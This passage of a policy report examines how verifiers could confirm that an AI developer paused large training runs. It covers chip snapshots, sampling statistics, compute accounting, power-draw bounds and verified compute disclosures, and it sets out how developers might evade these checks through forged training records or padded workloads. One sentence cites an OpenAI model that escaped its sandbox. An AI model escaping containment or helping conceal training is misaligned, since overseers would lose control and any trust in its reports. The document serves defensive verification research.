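A 95 per cent chance of detection means that the checks would miss a training run of the stated size at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the developer kept its promise, which also depends on how likely cheating seemed before the checks. By the formula for incomplete searches, a verifier who finds nothing would lower an initial 20 per cent probability of cheating to 1.2 per cent, and an initial 50 per cent to 4.8 per cent. The detection rate must also hold for the arrangement that is hardest to detect, since a developer that cheats will choose where and when to train.

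False alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If a verifier tests five honest developers every quarter for a year, and each test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one wrongful accusation is 64 per cent. With a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the chance is 18 per cent.

No check can reliably distinguish a developer just below the limit from one just above it. An honest developer therefore needs a lower figure, below which a false alarm is unlikely. If the limit on listed hardware is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the lower figure could be 10^24, which would allow a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP each.

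### A model wording

For the example developer, a claim that makes all these choices explicit could read:

> 1. From 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027 to 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2027, the developer did less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training on the 100,000 accelerators in the attached list, and less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP on all other hardware it owned, rented or used through another party. These totals cover all models together and count an operation in any number format as one FLOP.
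> 2. "Training" means any computation that sets or changes a model's weights in response to data, a score or another model's outputs, and any computation that produces such data, scores or outputs for that purpose. It includes pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, distillation and research experiments. It excludes converting existing weights to another number format, if the verifier can repeat the conversion.
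> 3. If the developer had reached the limit on the listed accelerators, the agreed checks would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, however the developer arranged the work. If it did less than 10^24 FLOP of training on them, the chance of a false alarm was at most 1 per cent.
> 4. For all other hardware, the verifier states separately how likely its search was to detect training at the limit, and how it made that estimate.
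> 5. These limits expire on 1 April 2027. Any later claim needs new limits that account for gains in training efficiency.

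## Sampling chips and asking where the weights came from

To test the part of this claim about listed accelerators, a verifier needs evidence that does not depend on what the developer chooses to report. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get it. Every chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory, inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the owner has to produce a training record for any weights they find.

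This design uses proof-of-learning differently from an ownership dispute, where the prover chooses which model to provide a history for. Here an inspector picks a chip, and the developer must provide the training history of the weights it held at some random moment. If the inspector finds weights that no record explains, the developer has broken the rules. Auditors look for unrecorded debts in a similar way, by starting with evidence such as later payments and checking whether the books account for it.

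### From a chip's memory to a training record

The first stage takes place on the chip. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the weights into shards and load one onto each chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) interrupts the work, copies the shard to the developer's own storage and computes a hash of the shard. The timing is random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights just before. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

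In the second stage, the developer has to explain each hash that inspectors collect by supplying the matching shard and a training transcript that leads to it, like the one in proof-of-training-data. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript's contents. It then loads the originals onto a trusted cluster, a small set of machines with no outside connection that both sides have secured. The cluster re-runs the relevant part of the training and reports whether the result matches the shard within tolerance. A shard holds millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run has practically no chance of producing a match. The developer needs transcripts for its small runs too, because inspectors can't tell from a shard alone how large a run it came from.

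During a pause, most explanations would be simpler. Chips that serve customers hold the frozen model, and the developer committed to its weights on day 0. A snapshot from one of these chips should match part of those weights, so the verifier doesn't need to re-run anything.

In the third stage, an international body would track chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners. Inspectors would sample chips from the directory, check each chip's serial number against it, read the chip's hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that doesn't want inspectors on its premises could send the servers to a neutral site.

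Shavit expects transcripts to be harder to verify than proofs-of-learning, because a developer hiding a run has the true history to work from and might use twice the original computation to produce a false one. It could claim that a shard was a fresh random starting point, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring all initial weights to come from a public generator and a short seed would rule out both claims.

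The developer could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training. It would not yet know which weights the chip would record, so it could not tailor the data and settings to the snapshot. Like proof-of-training-data, this does not work for reinforcement learning. Verifiers have one advantage because the developer must submit its transcript before it knows which tests they will use. Even so, Shavit left a provably secure and efficient method as an open problem.

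### How many chips to inspect

Suppose m of a developer's C chips took part in a hidden run and each of them holds a snapshot from it. If inspectors pick n chips at random, the probability that they find at least one is about

1 − (1 − m/C)^n

For a run on 1,000 of 100,000 chips, 300 inspections find one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The number of inspections depends heavily on the size of the run:

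| Chips in the hidden run | FLOP in 90 days | Inspections for 95% | Inspections for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 29 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 300 | 460 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2,950 | 4,500 |
| 8 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 31,000 | 44,000 |

Even the last row is optimistic for small experiments. A typical experiment of 10^21 FLOP would occupy eight chips for less than four days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the experiment would leave about three snapshots among all 100,000 chips.

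Shavit's full formula allows for chips that took part but saved nothing. To catch a run with probability p, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP a chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, Tm is the length of the monitoring period and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. H/(a·T) is the smallest number of chips that could do the work, and 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the probability that a participating chip saved a snapshot within one period. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, this probability is 95 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a year-long run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine 771 of 100,000 H100s over the year.

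That figure is for a hidden run that uses every chip at full speed, which is the hardest case to detect because it needs the fewest chips. Shavit also estimated that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of this size within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

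A developer does little to avoid detection by spreading the same work over fewer or more chips. If it trains on fewer chips for longer, each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that making a run even 100 times as long would reduce the chance of finding it by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. If a job that would take 1,000 chips 90 days were instead done on 9,000 chips in ten days, only 63 per cent of the chips would save a snapshot, but 300 inspections would almost certainly find one.

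A snapshot shows only how far a run had got when the chip saved it. The developer could hand over a genuine transcript up to that point and claim to have stopped there. The formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, because those leave snapshots from after they passed H. Under the model wording, a verifier can allow for this by raising the alarm at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the limit, since an honest developer does less than 10^24 FLOP of training on the listed accelerators.

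A run at the limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,600 accelerators for 90 days, and 185 inspections would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them. But the developer could rush through the first half on many accelerators and spread the second half over about 800. The verifier would then need about 370 inspections for the same chance of finding one of those 800. If the developer split the work into several smaller runs, no single transcript would reach the alarm level, and the verifier would have to add up the transcripts and estimate how many runs it had missed.

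### When the assumptions fail

These probabilities hold only if the snapshots are accurate. Chips must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and the manufacturer must sign only firmware that takes snapshots. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, but most hardware attacks cause damage that inspectors could see, so they could also catch the developer by finding a tampered chip. If the developer disabled snapshots on 1,000 chips and inspectors recognised the tampering only half the time, 300 inspections would have a 78 per cent chance of exposing it.

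A purely digital attack might leave no marks, and the probability could then fall to zero. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust enough. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If a flaw is built into the hardware, replacing the chips may be the only remedy. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

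The list of chips also has to be complete. If the 1,000 chips are missing from the directory, inspectors will never pick them. Inspectors may also be unable to check some listed chips, because hundreds of thousands of chips already in use by 2023 might lack the necessary security features. Shavit would also exempt some chips for now, because the same hardware runs climate models and other programs that have no weights to save, and firmware cannot easily distinguish these from training. With 5,000 exempt accelerators, the example developer could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 90 days, more than three times the limit for its whole list.

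Finally, the firmware has to identify the weights in the chip's memory. Different programs store them in different places, and a developer could scramble them or disguise them as temporary data. The snapshot would then contain the wrong numbers, or numbers that nobody could match to a model. One remedy is to save the program along with the memory, so the verifier can work out later where the weights were. A stricter remedy is to let chips run only programs checked and signed by a server the verifier trusts, but this would interfere much more with the developer's work.

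### Asking later models for their dates

A verifier can also ask where weights came from without changing any chips, by waiting until the developer deploys a model. Every model deployed after the pause would need a dated training record, and none of its training could fall within the pause.

To prove that it finished a model before the pause, a developer needs only a commitment to the final weights with a timestamp from before the pause. Proving that training began after the pause is harder, because the developer could train a model in February 2027, during the pause, and publish commitments in April as if the run were just starting. The seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, could be used to prevent this. The prover currently chooses part of the seed. If the verifier instead drew that part at random on the day the pause ended, nobody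 could have started a run with it earlier.

The developer might then start a new run with the valid seed and splice the secret model into its record. Choi and colleagues simulated such a splice with two GPT-2 runs. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data listed before the join in the transcript. When they smoothed out the jump by inserting averages of the two models, the inserted checkpoints failed the memorisation test.

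The record also has to belong to the model that customers are using. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed training claims that state a run's start and end times and are tied to the hash of the finished model. A developer could still sign a false date, and customers who reach a model over the internet can't hash its weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues receipts for inference, which could show that the model answering customers has a verified history. Developers often adjust a model between testing and release, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests secure audit trails that would let a verifier check whether one model is a slightly altered version of another.

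The rule would make secret training less profitable. To sell a model it had trained during the pause, a developer would have to forge a record or train the model again. Repeating the run would take the example developer only nine days on its declared accelerators, but it would double the computation. The developer would still know which data and settings work best. It could also train a new model on the secret model's outputs after the pause and submit a genuine record with acceptable dates, unless the rule also required it to explain where its data came from.

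A model that the developer uses only internally would never trigger the rule. Scher and Thiergart expect two important uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and AI development itself, to be difficult to detect from outside. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox had not been released. A secret model that writes code and designs experiments for its successor could give its owner a lead without being released to customers. Scher's catalogue includes testing models for capability gains that their records don't explain. Such tests might reveal the secret model's help in a later model, but only once the verifier had a model to test.

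Suppose that half of all developers who trained a model in secret would eventually release it, and that checking the training record would catch 90 per cent of those who did. The overall chance of detection is then 45 per cent. If every release passed the check, a verifier who began with a 20 per cent probability of secret training would lower it to about 12 per cent. If the verifier instead searched the chips, with a 95 per cent chance of detection, and found nothing, the probability would fall from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The verifier would also not have to wait for a release.

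### What existed by late 2026

Inspectors could already visit data centres and check serial numbers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as currently deployable and a chip registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari puts snapshots and training transcripts in a lower category, for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari estimates that the least mature mechanisms, including proof of training, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

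Some of the necessary parts were on the market. Nvidia's H100 has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture, loads only signed firmware at startup, and can produce signed reports on its state. A developer would still need firmware that takes snapshots. Baker and colleagues describe a related approach in which chips sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced each result. A limited open-source version exists, but a verifier checking a pause would also need assurance that the developer could not delete certificates or avoid creating them.

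Software for keeping records was more developed, but only for small models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working system that signs a record of each training job and lets outsiders check it, but it handles only classification and regression on tables and images. Choi and colleagues tried their memorisation tests on models with up to a billion weights. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could set up a registry of training transcripts in under a year, but that a method for re-running parts of them in a data centre trusted by both sides would take one to five years to develop.

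Other researchers were working on checks that do not require a copy of the weights. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measures how much of a chip's memory is in use. A verifier sends challenges at random times, as with Shavit's snapshots, and the chip has to compute the answers from a block of data in its memory within an expected time.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would then have to explain a random sample of it. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The device would make it hard to get a finished model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not stop a hidden run. Cankaya and colleagues have specified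 the device but not built it, and they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) looked for hidden training from outside the chip. The researchers clipped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and compared the current with recordings of permitted work. In their tests, the operator could run any software but could not touch the probe. The researchers did not test an operator who adjusts how the training is disguised to evade the detector.

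## Accounting for all declared computing capacity

A verifier can use snapshots and power probes to check for training one chip at a time, but it can also start from the total capacity of the listed accelerators. It calculates the most work that they could have done in 90 days, then subtracts the permitted work that they verifiably did. The remainder is the largest hidden run that they could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

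Let K be the most that the listed accelerators could have computed, and L(i) the least that declared workload i can have needed. The hidden computation H then satisfies

H ≤ K − [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n)]

Dividing the right-hand side by K gives the unaccounted share.

The verifier can thus derive a negative claim from positive ones. A proof-of-learning can establish each L(i), because it concerns work that did happen. Once the total is fixed, these lower bounds on the declared work give an upper bound on everything else.

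If re-running shows that the declared work needed 92 per cent of the example developer's capacity of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the other 8 per cent would be enough for an undeclared run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the limit for listed accelerators in the model wording. The developer may not have used this capacity for training, since some accelerators could have been idle or slow, but the verifier cannot rule out a run of that size.

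The ceiling holds only if K is no lower than the true total capacity and no L(i) is higher than the work actually done. A cautious verifier therefore overestimates the total and underestimates the work, which makes an honest developer appear to have had spare capacity when it did not.

Computing suits this kind of accounting better than the other inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues point out that high-end chips have few uses besides AI and take up a lot of space and power. Datasets and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, and electricity has many other uses.

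### From a list of chips to a remainder

Scher and Thiergart outline the same approach for confirming that known chips did no large training run. Together with Baker and colleagues' more detailed version, it gives five steps:

1. Inspectors count the accelerators, and sealed electricity meters record when each server is running. In the example, the total is 216 million accelerator-hours.
2. The developer keeps a register of every workload, showing which accelerators ran it and when, with commitments to the program, weights and data.
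3. The verifier sorts the entries into training, inference and other work.
4. A trusted cluster re-runs a random sample of the entries, and the verifier estimates the least computation that each kind of work needed.
5. The verifier subtracts the verified work from the total, and the developer has to show that too few accelerator-hours remain for a violation.

Scher and Thiergart call the argument in the last step "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying work.

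Accelerator-hours are the easiest part to count because the industry already bills by them. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that US cloud providers report each customer's computing to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year, supported by billing records. The formula for that computing is peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators. Bills are good evidence for the last two terms, but utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, is much harder to establish.

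Inspectors also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the power the grid delivers to a site with the power metered inside it, which could reveal a concealed group of machines.

To save effort, Scher and Thiergart would exclude sites that cannot support a large training run. But they warn that developers may be able to link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each into one run. In the example, even a single site of that size would be too large to exclude.

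Splitting a hidden run into smaller ones does not help the developer here, because the verifier subtracts all the computation accounted for from the total capacity of the declared machines. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study splitting or altering workloads to avoid regulation, and propose a way for cloud providers to detect it.

### When a workload is an alibi

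A verified workload rules out training only for the time it accounts for. An accelerator that spent an hour answering customers' questions at full speed cannot have spent that hour training, but if the answers needed only 50 minutes, it had ten minutes for other work.

The verifier therefore has to establish that the work took place and that it needed all the time claimed. Re-running a workload and getting the same result helps show that the work took place, but it may not show that all the time was needed, since the developer could have reached that result with less computation than it declared.

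If producing a valid proof-of-learning record always took at least as much computation as training, each record would show that at least that much chip time was not spent on training that a pause bans. The forgeries of 2022 broke this condition, since the least demanding took about a three-hundredth of the computation of honest training. Under a pause that covers only pretraining, a developer might declare that permitted fine-tuning took up 20 per cent of its capacity. If it forged those records with the same fraction of the computation, it would free almost all of that 20 per cent, or about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

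During a complete pause, developers have to account for most of their computing capacity with inference, and this evidence can fail for similar reasons. Some declared work may never have taken place. The developer may have prepared results in advance and loaded them when needed. It may also have padded a program with unnecessary instructions, so that the declared version seems to need more computation than a leaner version that produces the same output. In each case, the free capacity is the difference between the computation claimed and the computation needed.

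Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the form that programs can take. Training code, for example, would consist of separate functions for the loss, the gradients and the update rule:

W(t+1) = W(t) + u(g(1), …, g(t))

where g(t) is the gradient at step t and u is a simple function. The verifier could run each function in isolation and replace the gradient calculation with one it knows to be correct. This would leave far less room for irrelevant instructions or ready-made weights. Because code in this form may run slowly, the developer might also submit its original version for measuring speed, and the verifier would check that both give similar results.

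#### Duplicated work

A developer could run a job once and enter it in the register twice. Baker and colleagues treat this as a problem of checking declarations rather than measuring chips. Comparing the hashes of inputs and outputs would reveal exact copies, but a match wouldn't prove double-counting, because customers sometimes ask identical questions. A developer could also avoid a match by making a trivial change to the input, which gives a different hash. A verifier would also need to check that the requests came from real customers.

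Honest developers also duplicate computation within a training run. To save memory, their programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Training usually takes six FLOP per weight per token, two of them for the forward pass, so a program that repeats the entire pass does eight. If the verifier credits a developer with eight when it did only six, the developer could have used a quarter of the credited computation for something else. If the verifier credits only six, an honest developer that did eight will seem to have hidden a quarter of its work.

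Engineers call the number of unique operations "model FLOP" and the total, including repeats, "hardware FLOP". Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. Banning repeats would make training considerably less efficient, but inference normally has none, so repeats are less of a problem when a pause allows only inference.

Choices like these can decide whether a developer passes. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws based on computing thresholds. They propose seven principles for accounting standards that would be harder to game and would not penalise companies for reducing risks responsibly.

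### Measuring what the chips did

Chips have no dial that shows how much useful computation they have done. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of comparing the total with the declared work:

| Basis of the account | How the verifier measures the total | How much credit declared work receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip time** | Accelerator-hours in use | The hours it would take at the best achievable speed |
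| **Energy** | Operations, estimated from power use | Its model FLOP, with a limited allowance for repeats |
| **Physical signature** | Accelerator-hours in use | The hours whose power trace, or similar measurement, matches verified work |

#### Chip time

Under the chip-time method, the credit for a workload is

accelerator-hours = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, a workload of 10^25 FLOP accounts for 6.9 million accelerator-hours. If the verifier believes that 50 per cent was achievable, it credits only 5.6 million.

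The right utilisation figure is uncertain, because utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the workload, hardware and software quality. A verifier can estimate it from what others have achieved on similar systems or from a theoretical model of the workload. The verifier may also need to test the chip's peak speed itself, since a manufacturer could be helping the developer understate it.

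A small error in the verifier's estimate of the best achievable speed can leave room for a large hidden run. If the example developer's software is 10 per cent faster than the verifier thinks possible, the developer can finish the declared 90 days of work in 91 per cent of that time. At the faster speed, the remaining time is enough for a hidden run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep the hidden run below 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to know the best achievable speed to within 1.6 per cent. Baker and colleagues mention that when Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, so the weather alone can change the speed by as much as that margin.

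Assuming a very high speed would close that gap but cause false alarms. If a verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation and an honest developer manages only 40, a fifth of the developer's time will appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers use speeds that engineers can achieve in practice and help developers to reach them, perhaps with compensation. Governments may dislike such help because it transfers technology.

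Inference makes the estimate harder. Companies often give up throughput to answer customers quickly, and demand rises and falls during the day. A chip that is waiting for requests may be able to do plenty of other work while staying fully available to customers.

#### Energy

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter gives evidence of utilisation, but it could still miss some hidden computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much it could miss even if it read perfectly and nobody could tamper with it. They also assumed that the declared work really ran, which methods such as re-running and proof-of-learning would have to establish.

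The meter gives only the total energy,

E = r(dec) · C(dec) + r(hid) · C(hid) + E₀

where C(dec) and C(hid) are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r(dec) and r(hid) are the average energy per operation for each, and E₀ is the overhead for cooling, idling and the like. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and clock speed, and even the values it multiplies, all of which the developer controls. A developer could run its declared work as economically as possible, and spend the energy it saved on hidden work without exceeding what an honest developer might have used.

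Ignoring the overhead, the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity is at most

h · (r_high − r_low) / r_hid

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work needs, r_low and r_high are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hid is the lowest for a hidden one. Say the declared work needs half of the capacity and costs between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules per operation, while hidden operations cost at least 0.8. The developer could hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25 per cent of capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. If it used a number format twice as fast as the declared one, that time would be enough for work equal to 100 per cent of capacity, so energy is the tighter limit here.

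Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper limit, and the worst values may not all be possible at once. Even so, a schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 41 per cent. Under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work at an observed operating point, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

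These percentages refer to peak capacity, not to the lower speed that developers sustain in practice. At peak speed, the example's 100,000 accelerators could do about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If they behaved like A100s, a developer could still hide up to 4.6 × 10^25 operations under the strictest conditions, nine times the limit in the model wording. Energy readings can therefore reveal large discrepancies, but the verifier needs other evidence to exclude a run of 10^25 FLOP.

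#### Physical signatures

The pattern of power use over time contains more information than the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a detector fitted only to recordings of idle time and inference. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of short windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected, usually within seconds, all 188 episodes in which training shared time with declared inference.

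The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 25 million false alarms in 90 days, so a verifier would need a second test to check them. The recordings of permitted work also have to be genuine. When the researchers let the operator run training during the recordings, the detector could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier could make its own recordings by re-running the workloads on a trusted cluster, as long as the cluster's hardware is similar enough. Baker and colleagues also want researchers to test whether a developer could compress a workload into fewer hours while keeping its signature.

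### Re-running declared work

Random checks work well against entries that are entirely false, but a developer who overstates the computing used in every entry by 1.6 per cent, which frees enough capacity for a training run at the limit, is much harder to catch. Each re-run gives the correct output, and the excess is smaller than the uncertainty in the verifier's estimate of the best speed. Checking thousands more entries would not help, because the same uncertainty affects all of them.

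The verifier must be able to reproduce inference as well as training. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles and consider all of them fairly easy to remove. For example, models often choose words at random, so the developer has to record the random seeds. Some models send each request through only part of the network, and which part may depend on the other requests in the same batch, so the verifier has to re-run whole batches. Doing the arithmetic in whole numbers avoids most rounding differences.

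If the match is not exact, the two sides may disagree about how much cheating the mismatches could hide. The discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* includes a claim that current prototypes tolerate a 1 per cent error, so 1 per cent of a server's outputs could come from an undeclared model. A reply points out that the error applies to tokens, not whole answers. An honest answer of 1,000 tokens might have ten mismatches, but an answer from a different model would have far more. A developer could still try changing a few useful tokens in each answer, but the verifier can measure how improbable each mismatch is, which leaves room for only small deviations.

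Re-running also requires the developer to store what its customers wrote. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference, so privacy is the main obstacle. Some customers have agreements that bar the AI company from keeping their data. They could keep the records themselves, or the developer could store only a random sample that the verifier chooses from a list of hashes. If nobody keeps the records, the verifier has to find other evidence for the work or leave that work in the unaccounted share.

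Cryptographic proofs might eventually help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that a given answer came from it, and lists checks on pacing rules among the possible uses. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would be impractical, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to the computing used for inference. Such a proof identifies the model but not the chip time used, which the verifier would still have to estimate. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which a "hollow" model passed an earlier kind of proof of inference using little computing.

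Some data centres also run non-AI programs, such as scientific simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest moving these to other kinds of chips, or developing a method similar to proof-of-learning for each. A verifier who can do neither may have to examine the code or count the chip time as unexplained.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Two proposals from November 2026 would apply compute accounting to AI companies. Lifland called for verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports on how a company divides its computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers. A third-party auditor, ideally with government support, would check that the computing it can see matches the report and that the company uses no other computing. Lifland argues that almost every way of slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs something like this.

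A week later, Dean and Larsen set out how the disclosures could work. The company would log the chips, GPU-hours and time window of each workload, along with:

- for research, the person responsible, the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that it started;
- for inference, the customer's or employee's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training, plus a transcript unless an agreement forbids keeping one;
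- for safety monitoring, the model and the workload that it monitors.

The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the work by whether it improves AI capabilities. A separate estimate would cover idle computing, such as spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In the example disclosure, 64 per cent of the company's computing goes into capabilities research and 19 per cent into serving customers. After a slowdown, capabilities research would use 19 per cent and serving customers 51 per cent.

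About every two weeks, the company would publish these shares with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a wrongly classified project took up a tenth of the computing in that category, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of being in the sample. The public could judge a sampled project only by the company's description, so the auditor would need to look at the code.

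The categories would need adjusting for a pause on training. They divide work by its purpose, so a company could truthfully report no capabilities research and still break the pause if its safety team trained a model. Adding a log field for whether a workload changed any weights, or produced data for doing so, would make the disclosure match the definition in the model wording.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregate figures, such as the ratio of training to inference, are not enough to guard against covert development, and that verifiers need tamper-proof evidence of individual workloads. Dean and Larsen's log has an entry for each workload, so it could provide part of this evidence if the company had to commit to each entry as the workload ran. Otherwise, the company could rewrite the entries before the auditor arrived.

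#### Weaknesses its designers admit

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie, or that a group inside the company could deceive its own leadership. Two of the problems that worry them most could arise without a deliberate lie. The company might use outside computing, or it might gradually come to classify capabilities research as something else. They would have companies state explicitly that they do neither. The disclosures would first go in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. Dean and Larsen expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

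They published the proposal quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland describes his confidence as medium.

Some researchers would rather restrict which models a company uses than how much computing it uses. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, favours blocking the internal deployment of new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on research computing about as good or slightly better, though they may change their minds. Either policy would need the accounts, because an auditor cannot tell whether a company is using a forbidden model without knowing what all its machines are running.

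### What an error of 6 per cent would hide

Dean and Larsen argue that auditing measures beyond their basic method could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The figure is a judgement about how a proposed audit would perform, not a measurement from a working one.

As a share of all the example developer's computing, 6 per cent amounts to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Other unaccounted shares would leave room for the following runs:

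| Unaccounted share | Largest hidden run in 90 days | Compared with the limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10^26 FLOP | 20 times |
| 8% | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 times |
| 6% | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 times |
| 3.2% | 10^25 FLOP | 2 times |
| 1.6% | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Equal |
| 0.3% | 10^24 FLOP | A fifth |

An audit with a 6 per cent error could rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on these accelerators by a wide margin, but not one of 10^25 FLOP. It would have to be almost four times as accurate to support the model wording.

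The same error is less of a problem for the policy Dean and Larsen have in mind. If a company reported keeping capabilities research to a cap of 15 per cent and the true figure was 21, it would still have cut that share considerably from 64. But a pause sets the permitted share close to zero, so the error is larger than the share the verifier is trying to measure.

A fixed percentage also leaves room to hide more computing as companies grow. For a developer with a million accelerators, 6 per cent of 90 days' computing is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 took to train. Publishing disclosures every two weeks would not by itself reduce the total, because a developer could hide part of the same run in each period.

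Idle capacity is one of the easier parts of the remainder to remove. The example disclosure lists 7 per cent of computing as idle, which alone would exceed the total error of 6 per cent if the auditor could not verify it. Inspectors could disconnect and seal the spare machines, so that the company would not have to show what they were doing. When choosing which chips to inspect for snapshots, inspectors could also favour accelerators with poorly documented work, while still picking some at random. Snapshots do not depend on estimates of speed, so they could reveal a run small enough to fit within the accounting error.

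Few of these tools are ready for use. Scher and Thiergart call a computing cluster that rival states would both trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list reliable sensors, models of efficient workloads and checks for deceptive code among the unsolved problems. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better verification, the data centres could run again to serve customers.

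## Allowing inference while ruling out training

Snapshots and compute accounting let a verifier look for signs of training on the developer's machines, but they don't prevent it. A verifier could instead make large-scale training impractical on every machine it knows about, most crudely by switching the machines off. It would then depend much less on records of what those machines had been doing.

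### Switched-off data centres

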